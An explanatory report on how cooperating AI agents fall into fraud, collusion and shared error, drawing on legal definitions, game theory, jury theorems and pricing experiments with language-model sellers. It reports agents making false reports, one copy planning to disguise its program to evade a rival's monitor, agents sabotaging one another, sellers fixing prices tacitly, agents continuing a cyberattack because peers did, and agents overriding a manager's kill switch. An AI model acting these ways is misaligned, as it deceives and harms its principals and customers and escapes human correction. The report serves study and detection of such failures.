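# Fraud, Collusion and Systematic Error Among Cooperating AI Agents, and How to Detect Them

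## What counts as fraud, collusion and systematic error among AI agents

Fraud, collusion and systematic error are three ways a group of AI agents can fail the people it works for. An AI agent is a program built around an AI model, usually a large language model (a system trained to produce text), that uses tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system to pursue a task over many steps with little human input. When several agents work together, one agent's falsehood or mistake can spread to the others through messages, shared files and trades. The three failures can look identical from outside, for example when every agent has approved a transfer that sent money to the wrong place, so a company that mistakes a shared error for collusion will search for secret messages that do not exist.

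### How agents work together

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and starts again. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when the behaviour of one can depend on another, whether through a direct message, a call from one program to another or a file that both can edit. A company can run many copies of the same agent at once, and each copy counts as a separate agent with its own task and history. A swarm is a large group of agents that run in parallel and can read one another's output. A group's topology is the pattern of which agents can message which others, such as a chain, a star around one central agent, or a full mesh in which every agent can message every other. An agent's principal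 is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts, and its trace is the record of its messages, tool calls and, where kept, written reasoning.

A company's purchasing team might consist of three agents. The buyer collects quotes from suppliers and drafts orders. The checker compares each order and invoice with the quotes, the budget and the delivery record. The payment agent transfers the money once the checker has approved. This arrangement follows separation of duties, an old office rule that nobody may both start and approve a consequential transaction. Reid and colleagues count this rule among the practices that organisations can extend from people to agents.

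The buyer might direct the other two agents as it would any other tool, by sending a request and getting back a result. Anthropic's research post *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents already work together efficiently this way, but have trouble when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The three agents would be in that position if they all edited one shared order file. When the buyer shops for office chairs, it also deals with selling agents whose principals want a higher price. The team therefore cooperates internally while competing with outside agents, and conduct that is welcome in one setting may be forbidden in the other.

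Teams of this kind are still uncommon in business. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups about the market in mid-2026. Organisations had many agents but rarely connected them deliberately. The main exception was coding software that hands subtasks to worker agents. The rarity of such teams helps explain why so much of the evidence on agent groups comes from laboratories.

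### The legal elements of fraud and the behavioural test

Fraud, in everyday terms, is deceiving someone to obtain a gain or cause a loss. For a civil claim in New York, the New York Appellate Digest (2016) lists a false representation of fact, knowledge that it is false, intent to make someone rely on it, justifiable reliance, and damages. Other states do not always require actual knowledge that the statement is false. California's model jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1900. Intentional Misrepresentation* (2024), also accepts a statement made recklessly and without regard for its truth. North Carolina's, in the UNC School of Government's *Fraud* (2018), covers a positive assertion by someone who has no idea whether it is true, though the jury must also find that the speaker intended to deceive and that the plaintiff was deceived. Criminal law does not always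 require reliance or loss. Under the *Fraud Act 2006*, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation with intent to gain, to cause loss or to expose someone to a risk of loss, so a lie that nobody believes can be enough.

Knowledge and intent are states of mind, and the discussion of legal responsibility covers whether software can have either in law. Experimenters usually avoid the question by defining terms through behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes deception as taking actions designed to mislead others. The word "designed" still implies intent, and Reid and colleagues are more cautious. When they write that an agent plans or colludes, they mean that its output would count as planning or colluding if a human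 produced it, and they claim nothing about understanding or intent.

In practice, researchers build a small simulated world, set its facts and count the messages that contradict them. In one of Anthropic's tests, a listening agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sent false reports at a fixed rate. A lie in that test is a report that does not match the simulated road, so researchers do not need to determine what the scout believed.

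A false statement can be a lie or a mistake, however, so researchers need a proxy for what the agent knew. An obvious one is whether the agent had the true figure in front of it when it sent the false one. The agent's written reasoning can provide further evidence. In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of one model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first were not told about each other. One copy wrote a plan to make its version of the program identify itself as a rival's, so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. The plan recorded the false statement, the fact that it was false, and its purpose. Even this kind of evidence needs caution, because written reasoning is itself model output and may not be what produced the action.

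### When an error looks like fraud, and fraud like an error

Suppose the purchasing team's delivery database fails to respond and the buyer writes "delivery confirmed" anyway. The checker approves the invoice, the payment agent sends £40,000, and the chairs never arrive. There is a false statement, reliance on it and a loss, and anyone reading the bank records would wonder whether the buyer was colluding with the supplier. But the trace may show only that the buyer filled a gap with plausible text. Reid and colleagues list fabricated answers among the known weaknesses of language models.

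For a human clerk, the nearest legal category would be negligent misrepresentation. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1903. Negligent Misrepresentation* (2025) defines this as a statement the speaker may honestly have believed but had no reasonable grounds to believe. The fit is imperfect because a confident assertion with no information behind it also comes close to recklessness, so even a human speaker's case would depend on intent.

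Fraud can look like carelessness. Suppose a supplier's selling agent sends an invoice for £900, receives the money and sends the invoice again under a new number, and the company pays twice. The agent's trace contains the first payment, followed by a plan to change the number so that the checker's comparison finds no match. That is fraud by any behavioural test. If the checker had caught the second invoice, a New York civil claim would fail because there would have been no reliance and no loss, but the wording of the *Fraud Act 2006* would still fit a person who had tried the same thing.

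Auditors have long distinguished between intentional and unintentional bias. In *Professional Skepticism in Fraud Going Concern Standards* (2025), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board explains that bias in management's assessment of its own company may be either, and that it becomes fraudulent when management intends to mislead. The board adds that susceptibility to bias may grow with uncertainty, complexity and subjectivity. A figure that leans in a convenient direction is therefore a reason to look closer, but not proof of fraud.

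### Collusion and legitimate cooperation

Collusion is coordination among some agents that benefits them at the expense of the people or system they should serve. Hammond and colleagues note that the term has no universal definition but generally refers to secretive cooperation at a third party's expense, usually in breach of a law, rule or ethical standard. The checker and the buyer are cooperating as the company wishes when the checker asks for a missing quote and the buyer supplies it. If the checker agrees to pass every order under £5,000 unread so that both agents clear their queues faster, they are colluding against the company, even though their messages may use the same channel and even the same tone.

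Reid and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" only for agents with different principals, and classify agents that cover for each other as a case of coordinated deception. A wider definition of collusion that includes these agents is more useful for a purchasing team, where a checker is useful only if it is independent. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026), a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, likewise uses "collusion" for agents that coordinate in settings meant to keep them independent. Anderson also describes a trade-off in which developers want agents that coordinate well, but agents that readily defer to a group are easier to draw into large-scale collusion.

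Collusion is explicit when agents communicate about the scheme, and tacit when it arises from watching and responding to others' actions without any agreement. Anthropic produced possible examples of both in a pricing game with three to eight sellers, each with the same wholesale cost and the aim of maximising its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When every direct channel was removed, they used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching alone would be weak evidence, because sellers in fierce competition also arrive at a common price, close to cost. The test is whether the price stays above the competitive level.

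Reid and colleagues add steganographic collusion, in which agents signal through channels that evade detection. Hammond and colleagues doubt that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion will hold for agents whose communication looks nothing like ours. They also point out that decisions can be correlated through a common cause as well as through messages. For example, two sellers built on the same model may quote the same price because they computed the same answer.

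### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues place collusion in a broader classification of failures, based on how far the agents' goals coincide and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. The survey's experiment paired two driving models, one trained on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and the other on the Indian convention of pulling left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Blocking the road served neither model's goal. In the purchasing team, miscoordination might mean that the buyer and the payment agent each leave the other to convert euros.

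Conflict arises between agents whose goals differ. Hammond and colleagues use the term for any result that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another, which includes wars, lawsuits and overfishing. For example, a buying agent told to cut costs and another told to speed up delivery might repeatedly cancel each other's purchases. Collusion, the remaining case, is unwanted cooperation between agents.

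The survey treats deception as arising from unequal information and differing interests, and it puts the spread of errors under network effects. It has no separate categories for fraud and error. It calls such network factors largely independent of the agents' incentives, so an agent can pass on a wrong number without any motive to do so.

### Random and systematic error

A systematic error recurs in the same direction, so more agents or more runs do not average it out. Suppose the checker misses one bad invoice in ten at random. If a second checker also misses one in ten, independently of the first, only one bad invoice in a hundred gets past both. But if every miss comes from the model reading the continental "1.250" as one and a quarter instead of one thousand two hundred and fifty, a second copy of the same model will misread it too, and always on the low side.

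Correlated errors are errors that different agents make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. They need not all be in the same direction. Two checkers may misread the same blurred scans, with some amounts too high and others too low. In an error cascade, one agent's mistake spreads to others that build on its output, as when the payment agent acts on the buyer's invented delivery. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now an old model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in varying styles. By the eighth rewrite, the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text had fallen from about 96% to under 60%. Some of that loss may come from the styles themselves, since a humorous version for teenagers may call for less detail.

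When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same moment, 18 of them happened to give a new branch of their software project the same name. The duplication was harmless, but Anthropic infers that if one such agent makes a bad decision, many others probably will too. It expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and run on different models. If three agents approve the same false invoice, they may be colluding, or they may be copies of one model making the same mistake, and someone has to check to find out which.

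### Instructed, incentivised and unprompted

Studies of misbehaving agents differ most in the reason researchers gave the agents to misbehave. Misconduct is instructed when someone told the agents to misbehave. The extreme case is Anthropic's lying scout, a script written to send false reports. Such a test can measure how much harm a liar does and how well others cope, but not how often agents lie. Misconduct is incentivised when nobody told the agents to misbehave, but they were rewarded for something misbehaviour helps them achieve. In the pricing game, the sellers' assigned aim was profit, and fixing prices raises profit.

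Misconduct is unprompted when an agent has neither been asked to commit it nor been given an incentive to. Clear examples are hard to find because almost every task gives an agent something to finish. In the experiment with the three programming languages, agents shut down one another's processes and disabled one another's accounts, though nobody had asked them to sabotage anything. Each had a goal that it could not complete while the others pursued theirs, so "incentivised" is the more accurate label. An unprompted case would be a checker that concealed the buyer's mistakes even though it had no queue to clear and no score to protect.

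The labels can also apply to incidents outside the laboratory, with some care about whose instructions count. Anderson describes a campaign in which a hacking group directed Claude agents, and another case in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through channels that nobody had intended for that purpose. The hackers split their operation into harmless-looking pieces, so the instruction to do wrong applied to the agents as a group and need not have appeared in any single agent's task.

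### What each kind of evidence can show

Theorists derive consequences from stated assumptions about goals and information. They can show that a cartel would be stable, or that a majority vote would fail, if the assumptions hold, but not whether real agents satisfy them. One measure they use is regret, the gap between the result achieved and the best result available under a stated comparison. In simulated markets, researchers can rerun the same market with one feature changed and so identify causes, though only inside the simulation. Hammond and colleagues remark that most work on AI collusion is either speculative or confined to simple settings. Field data come from real firms and customers, but researchers have far less control over the conditions. In Germany, profit margins rose after petrol stations adopted pricing software. Collusion is a plausible explanation, but an economist with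 only the prices cannot see how the software arrived at them.

Staged fraud shows what agents can do when instructed, and gives defenders examples to practise on. In error-injection experiments, the researcher plants a known mistake and follows it through the group. The researcher then knows where the error began, but a planted mistake may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make on their own. Observing a group at an ordinary task comes closest to unprompted behaviour. The difficulty is validity, Reid and colleagues' term for how well a test result predicts behaviour in deployment. Validity falls whenever test conditions differ from real ones.

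Investigations of incidents have no such gap, since the harm happened. But they cover only the incidents that somebody noticed, so they can't show how often such incidents happen, and the circumstances can be unusual. For example, OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring systems in the tests that led to its agents' attack on another company. Anderson also calls some of his claims about the episode "somewhat speculative".

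Tests of detectors measure how well a monitor (a person, program or model that checks agents' behaviour for signs of misconduct) performs on cases whose answers the researchers know. They produce a detection rate and a false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases that the detector flags. Related tests measure how well a detector performs failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step that caused a group's failure. A detector that scores well on staged collusion may still miss a scheme that nobody has thought to stage. Legal sources address which person or company is responsible for what an agent did. Most were written with human wrongdoers in mind, and they offer little help in deciding whether the buyer's "delivery confirmed" was a lie.

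## What game theory and probability predict about groups of agents

Economists developed the theory of collusion to explain cartels, and the theory of group error goes back to an eighteenth-century theorem about juries. Both rest on a few assumptions, so we can see which assumption would have to fail for real agents to behave differently from what the theories predict.

### When collusion pays

Suppose n sellers offer the same product and have the same cost per unit. In each round, every seller names a price, all the customers buy from the cheapest, and sellers that tie share the sales equally. If there is only one round, each seller has a reason to slightly undercut any rival's price that is above cost, so the price falls to cost. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because two sellers are enough to eliminate all profit (Milliou, lecture slides, Athens University of Economics and Business).

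Repeating the game changes the result. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the condition for collusion to last. Let π be the profit a monopolist would earn in one round, and let the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of £1 earned in the next round. Every seller charges the monopoly price as long as all the others have done so. If anyone undercuts, all of them price at cost from then on.

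- A loyal seller earns π/n in every round, which is worth (π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π/(n(1 − δ)) today.
- A seller that undercuts very slightly takes the whole market once, earns π, and then earns nothing.
- Loyalty pays if π/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The discount factor needed to sustain a cartel is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. If three sellers could earn £900 a round between them, a loyal seller gets £300 a round. With a discount factor of 0.9, that income is worth £3,000, more than the £900 from undercutting once. With a discount factor of 0.6, it is worth only £750, so the cartel collapses. Larger groups are harder to hold together because each member has a smaller share to protect and more sales to steal. The threat of a price war is also believable, because once the others price at cost, a seller would lose money by charging less and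 sell nothing by charging more.

These sellers are incentivised, and their collusion is tacit. It is easier to sustain when they can change prices quickly. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if two sellers can change their prices only every five rounds, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.87, because a seller that cheats profits for longer before its rival can respond. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes shortens that delay, which lowers the threshold.

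The condition is too easy to meet. Glenn Ellison, an economist at MIT, pointed out in a 2022 lecture that it would allow 100 firms to collude perfectly even if each took a month to notice a price cut. He does not think such collusion typically happens. Pricing at cost forever is also a stable outcome of the same game, however patient the sellers are, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory does little to predict which outcome an industry will reach. The pricing experiments address whether AI sellers actually form cartels.

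### A known last round and hidden prices

If the sellers know that round 20 is the last, nobody can punish a price cut in that round, so they all undercut each other. They can all foresee that the price in round 20 will be at cost whatever happens in round 19, so they have no reason to keep prices high in round 19 either. The same argument applies to round 18 and so on back to the first round, so these sellers would never collude if they were fully rational.

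An uncertain ending undermines collusion less than a known one. *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (2015), a set of worked notes, covers a market that has probability α of closing after each round. The minimum patience needed to sustain collusion among n sellers becomes (1 − 1/n)/(1 − α). For three sellers and a 10% chance of closure, it rises from 0.67 to 0.74. For two sellers and a 50% chance, it reaches 1, so no realistic degree of patience is enough. Telling the agents in an experiment how many rounds they will play therefore changes what theory predicts.

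Cartels also have to detect cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues and Ellison both use a simplified version of Green and Porter's model, in which two sellers see only their own sales and each round has a probability μ of no customers. A seller with no sales cannot tell whether demand vanished or the rival secretly cut its price. If the sellers ignored such rounds, each could cheat and blame bad luck, so they cannot keep the monopoly price in every round. They can keep it most of the time if, whenever one of them sells nothing, both price at cost for a fixed number of rounds before returning to the monopoly price. If price wars last forever, collusion requires a discount factor δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − μ)). When one round in five has no customers, this threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and when half the rounds have none, collusion is impossible.

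In this equilibrium nobody cheats, yet price wars still break out. Ellison concludes that a price war can be a sign that a cartel is working well. Occasional collapses in agents' prices therefore don't rule out collusion.

### Sellers that are copies of one model

So far we have assumed that the sellers decide independently. But two sellers that run on the same AI model may make the same choice, which can lead to high prices even in a single round. Suppose each seller chooses a high or low price once. If both choose high, each earns £500, and if both choose low, each earns £400. If only one chooses low, it earns £800 and the other earns nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Here, cooperation means collusion against the sellers' customers.

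*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium for agents that take their similarity into account. An agent that considers switching from the high price to the low one assumes that the other will switch too with probability b. Switching is then worth £800(1 − b) + £400b, compared with £500 for staying, so the high price holds if b is at least 0.75. For exact copies b is 1, and the paper proves that copies that reason this way must settle on whichever common strategy gives them the highest payoff. Such sellers don't need the threat of punishment in future rounds to keep prices high, so a known last round no longer breaks up the cartel.

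Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound. As *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes, the choice closely resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to treat one's own choice as evidence of something it does not cause. Causal decision theorists hold that a seller should take the low price because its choice has no effect on its copy. Evidential decision theorists reply that it should choose the high price because doing so is strong evidence that the copy will too. Programs that can read each other's code avoid the dispute, because a program that cooperates only with exact duplicates of itself gives its opponent a clear reason to be one.

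Kundu and colleagues tested nine language models on a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, sampling each decision ten times. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it gave a similarity score, six models never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching fully somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its highest rate, but stopped cooperating as the score rose further. Agents that share a model can therefore collude in this way, but they will not necessarily do so.

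Exact copies are also rare in practice, since they need the same model, surrounding software and prompt, and competing sellers have different principals. The guarantee for near-copies is weaker in larger groups. At 95% similarity, a two-player equilibrium can fall short of the best common outcome by at most 5% of the range of possible payoffs, but with eight players the limit is about 30%. The models also cooperated less when the game had more than two players.

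### How errors add up in a chain

Errors are simpler to model than fraud or collusion because they don't involve motives. If a purchase order passes through ten steps and each step is independently right with probability p, the whole order is right with probability p¹⁰. At 99% per step, that is 90.4%. At 95%, it is 59.9%, so about four orders in ten are wrong even though each step is quite reliable.

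This calculation assumes that no later step corrects an earlier mistake. If a checker corrected half the errors at each step, the effective accuracy would rise from 95% to 97.5% per step, and the chain's from 59.9% to 77.6%. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. The chain is right 95% of the time if all ten steps fail on the same difficult 5% of orders, but only 50% of the time if no two steps fail on the same order. Correlated errors therefore help a chain, because they fall on orders that were already wrong. Researchers have fitted richer models of error spread to the behaviour of actual agent groups, and these belong with the error-injection experiments.

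### When voting helps

A company can instead give the same question to several agents and take the majority answer. Suppose five agents each judge whether an invoice is valid, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.5%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 41.0%
- all five right: 0.8⁵ = 32.8%

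The total is 94.2%. Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, proved the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists its conditions as a choice between two options, a majority vote, and voters who are competent and independent. If each voter is right with the same probability above one half, larger groups (of odd size) are right more often, and their accuracy approaches 100% as they grow. If that probability is below one half, accuracy instead falls toward zero as groups grow. A majority of five independent agents that are each right 40% of the time is right only 31.7% of the time.

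Majority voting is less reliable when agents' errors are correlated. Suppose five agents all give one shared answer half the time and judge independently the other half, with each agent right 80% of the time in both cases. The majority is right 94.2% of the time when they judge independently, but only 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 94.2% = 87.1% of the time overall. Adding more agents cannot raise this above 90%. About 15% of the group's unanimous verdicts are wrong, compared with about 0.1% if the agents always judged independently.

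Majority voting can even make a group less accurate than its individual members. Suppose three agents are all correct on 40% of cases, and only one is correct on the other 60%, with each agent equally likely to be that one. Each agent is then correct 60% of the time, but the majority is correct only 40% of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, find a fundamental tension between the jury theorem's two main premises, independence and competence. Agents that read the same forged delivery note, for example, tend to go wrong together, so their votes are not independent. One can restore independence by considering only cases with that forged note, where any remaining differences between the agents may be chance. But in those cases each agent is more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence premise fails.

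Measurements suggest that the correlation between agents' errors can be large. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study by McDonnell and colleagues of a triage system with three agents. Joint errors occurred 3.53 times as often as they would have if the agents' errors were independent, and 57.2% of errors came when the agents agreed. A rule that sends a case to a human only when the agents disagree would have missed those errors.

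### Information cascades

Voting works best when agents reach their answers separately. When they answer in turn and can see earlier answers, they may stop using their own information. Banerjee described this mechanism in 1992, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research since then. In an information cascade, an agent's best action is the same whatever its private information.

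Suppose agents decide one at a time whether to approve a new supplier, who is equally likely to be good or bad. Each agent runs a private check that is right 80% of the time. It sees the earlier decisions but not the earlier checks, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. The supplier is bad, and the first five checks come out good, good, bad, bad, bad. The first two agents approve. The third has a bad result, but it can infer that the first agent's check was good and that the second's probably was. Together these outweigh its own result, leaving a 60% chance that the supplier is good, so it approves. The fourth agent knows that the third would have approved whatever its check showed, so it learns nothing from that decision. It therefore approves despite its own bad result, and every later agent approves for the same reason, whatever its own check shows.

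If the same checks had arrived with two bad results first, every agent would have rejected the supplier. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the long-run chance of a correct cascade as p(p + 1)/(2(1 − p + p²)), where p is the accuracy of one check. At 80% accuracy this is 85.7%, so an unlimited sequence of agents that watch one another does worse than five agents that vote separately. If every agent published the result of its check as well as its decision, later agents would become almost certain of the truth.

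A cascade rests on little evidence, even though it looks like strong agreement. One more published check can be enough to make the next agent consult its own result again. Putting a better-informed agent first can make things worse, because everyone then defers to it and the group's choice depends on a single check. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, and that US Navy courts still use a similar order. By the same reasoning, a company should let its strongest model vote last. Slight overconfidence in an early agent can help, because an agent that trusts its own check too much reveals the result to the others.

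In Banerjee's version, agents choose a point on a continuous scale and gain only if they choose exactly the right one, so copying a predecessor's exact choice can be best. In both versions, every agent reasons correctly and wants the right answer.

### Why a safe agent may not make a safe group

Groups can also lack a safety property that every member has. One such property is corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept human correction, including being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a reason a single agent might accept correction. If an action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the human, acting at once is worth 0 on average. Waiting for a human who knows the true value and blocks the bad action is worth 0.5. An agent unsure of what the human wants therefore gains by deferring.

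Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, extend the analysis to several agents and to humans who sometimes make mistakes. They call an agent individually corrigible if it prefers to wait when all the others have switched off. If the agent's estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits when μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β), where β measures how erratic the human is. When σ and β both equal 1, that range is −0.5 to 0.5.

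In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each can launch its campaign and override the marketing manager's kill switch, ask the manager, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. The table gives the expected payoffs, with the first agent's before the second's.

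| | Second launches | Second asks | Second scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the second agent scraps its campaign, the first prefers to ask, with 0.49 instead of 0.48. The same holds with the roles reversed, so both agents are individually corrigible. But if the second agent asks, the first does better by launching, with 0.41 instead of 0.39. Once the first launches, the second also prefers to launch, with 0.10 instead of 0.03. Launching without asking the manager is the only pair of choices that neither agent would change alone. An agent that asks lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money, and launching removes that option. Both agents are trying to maximise the same firm's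 profit and differ only in their beliefs.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility does carry over to the group when the value of acting together is the sum of the separate values, because the other agent's contribution is then the same whatever the first agent does. This exception can fail when acting together adds even a small amount of extra value. If it adds 0.15, for example, an agent that values its own action at 0.4 in effect faces a value of 0.55, which is outside the range where it waits. They report the same kind of failure for several other ways of combining the values.

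An earlier version of the paper has a simpler example, in which two nations' cyber-defence agents detect the same threat. If both wait for human approval, each nation gets a payoff of 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. Agrawal and colleagues show that both outcomes are stable, so an agent that expects the other to act will act too. The proofs show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. They also assume that the agents move simultaneously, cannot communicate and never revise their beliefs. Anderson adds monitorability to the properties that a group can lack even when every member has it.

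### What the mathematics leaves out

All of these results assume agents with fixed payoffs, accuracies or beliefs, whereas a language-model agent has a prompt and a training history. An instruction to maximise profit does not set a selling agent's discount factor, and how far ahead the agent plans may depend on the prompt's wording. In tests by Kundu and colleagues, some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same relationship as a difference instead of a similarity. Three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Neither wording alters the payoffs, so standard game theory gives no reason for either to affect cooperation.

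The game-theory models also leave out communication. Sellers in the repeated game must arrive at the same high price without talking, whereas the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game could propose one. Communication might also help the two advertising agents agree to ask the manager, though Agrawal and colleagues warn that agents could misrepresent their intentions.

The correlation between agents' errors can vary with their environment. Anderson points out that many agents may share an environment, such as one company's codebase, and that some feature of it could make them all misbehave at once. Agents whose errors look independent in ordinary tests could still fail together in that environment.

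Cascade theory covers what agents believe about a question with a right answer, but agents can also adopt one another's methods and excuses. Anderson describes an OpenAI agent that reasoned it should continue a cyberattack because its peers were doing it. He cautions that such agents may already have been inclined to cheat. He also reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under a coordinating agent helped make them defer to others. This deference could start a cascade sooner than the evidence justifies. In the supplier example, agents that always followed the first decision would be right 80% of the time, no better than one agent working alone.

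## Price collusion in simulated markets and in field data

Economists have run pricing programs in simulated markets to see whether sellers reach the high prices that theory allows. In all the simulations described here, nobody told the sellers to fix prices, but each seller's goal was profit, so they had an incentive to collude.

### Learning algorithms and the standard test market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built a market that many later experiments have borrowed. Two sellers set their prices at the same moment in each period. Their products differ slightly, so a seller that charges a little more than its rival loses some of its customers but not all of them. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first seller's share of the customers is

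e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

where the final 1 represents the option of buying nothing.

Researchers compare the sellers' prices with two benchmarks. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price alone, is 1.47 in this market. It is above cost because the products are not identical. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would charge, is 1.92. With 100 customers, each seller earns 22.29 at the competitive price and 33.75 at the monopoly price. A common measure of collusion is how far profits have moved from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%). Each seller still has a good reason to cheat. If it cut its price to 1.60 while its rival stayed at 1.92, it would earn about 41 and its rival about 17.

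Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a Q-learning algorithm, which estimates how profitable each price will be given the sellers' recent prices. The algorithm usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates its estimates from the profit it earns. The algorithms started with no information about the market and could not communicate, but they ended up charging more than the competitive price. They also learned to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods until prices were high again. The theory of tacit collusion describes this pattern of reward and punishment.

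Economists disagree about what this result means. Some argue that the algorithms had not tried enough low prices to discover that undercutting is profitable. Others have found that the outcome depends on the algorithm's design, particularly whether it also learns from the profits it would have earned at other prices. Another objection was that few firms had a practical reason to use Q-learning, because it needs a long and costly training period and competitors can easily exploit it.

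### Language models as sellers

Language models are already trained, which removes the practical objection. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) used the same market but had GPT-4 set both sellers' prices for 300 periods. In each period the model received its unit cost, both sellers' prices over the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. The researchers did not tell it how demand worked or that its rival was also a program. The sellers could not exchange messages.

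Fish and colleagues ran two prompts 21 times each. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. The first also warned against anything that would undermine profitability. The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and noted that a seller usually sells more when it charges less than its competitor. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. The second prompt led to an average price of 1.69 over the last 50 periods and an average profit of 28.6, about 55% of the way to monopoly profits. Prices were higher with the first prompt, profits came close to the monopoly level, and some sellers charged more than a monopolist would.

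Only one prompt told the agents that lower prices attract customers, but agents given the other prompt consistently agreed with this when the researchers asked them. The two groups had the same knowledge and behaved differently because of what their prompts emphasised. The wording mattered even more in a separate auction experiment. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, so competition should have pushed their bids up to its full value. Agents kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit when their prompt stressed that lower bids mean higher profits, compared with 0.6% when it stressed that higher bids win more auctions.

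A shopkeeper who never mentions competitors could therefore end up with a pricing agent that avoids competing with them. Asking the model about this beforehand is little help. GPT-4 answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a user into collusion.

Another objection is that the simulated market is unrealistically stable. Fish and colleagues partly addressed this by adding random shocks to demand, and prices stayed high. But the shocks moved the benchmark prices by less than 0.1%. They also could not hide cheating, as random demand does in the theory of price wars, because each agent saw its rival's exact price after every period. Costs stayed constant, so the experiments don't show whether agents could keep prices high while costs were changing.

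In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their GPT-4 experiment with GPT-5.2, using the prompt that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit was 27.19, about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Despite two years of progress, the models still did not compete fully, at least in this market.

### Do the agents punish price cuts?

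High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a seller might charge too much through ignorance or inertia. Collusion in the economist's sense requires sellers to avoid cutting prices because they expect rivals to respond. Fish and colleagues looked for this expectation in the agents' written plans. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

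To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Over 3,024 trials, its price was higher by about 0.04 on average, which is small relative to the monopoly markup over cost of 0.92. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered the price by about the same amount. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes, which could account for part of these effects. But the two kinds of sentence moved the price in opposite directions, which suggests that the agents acted on the content of their plans.

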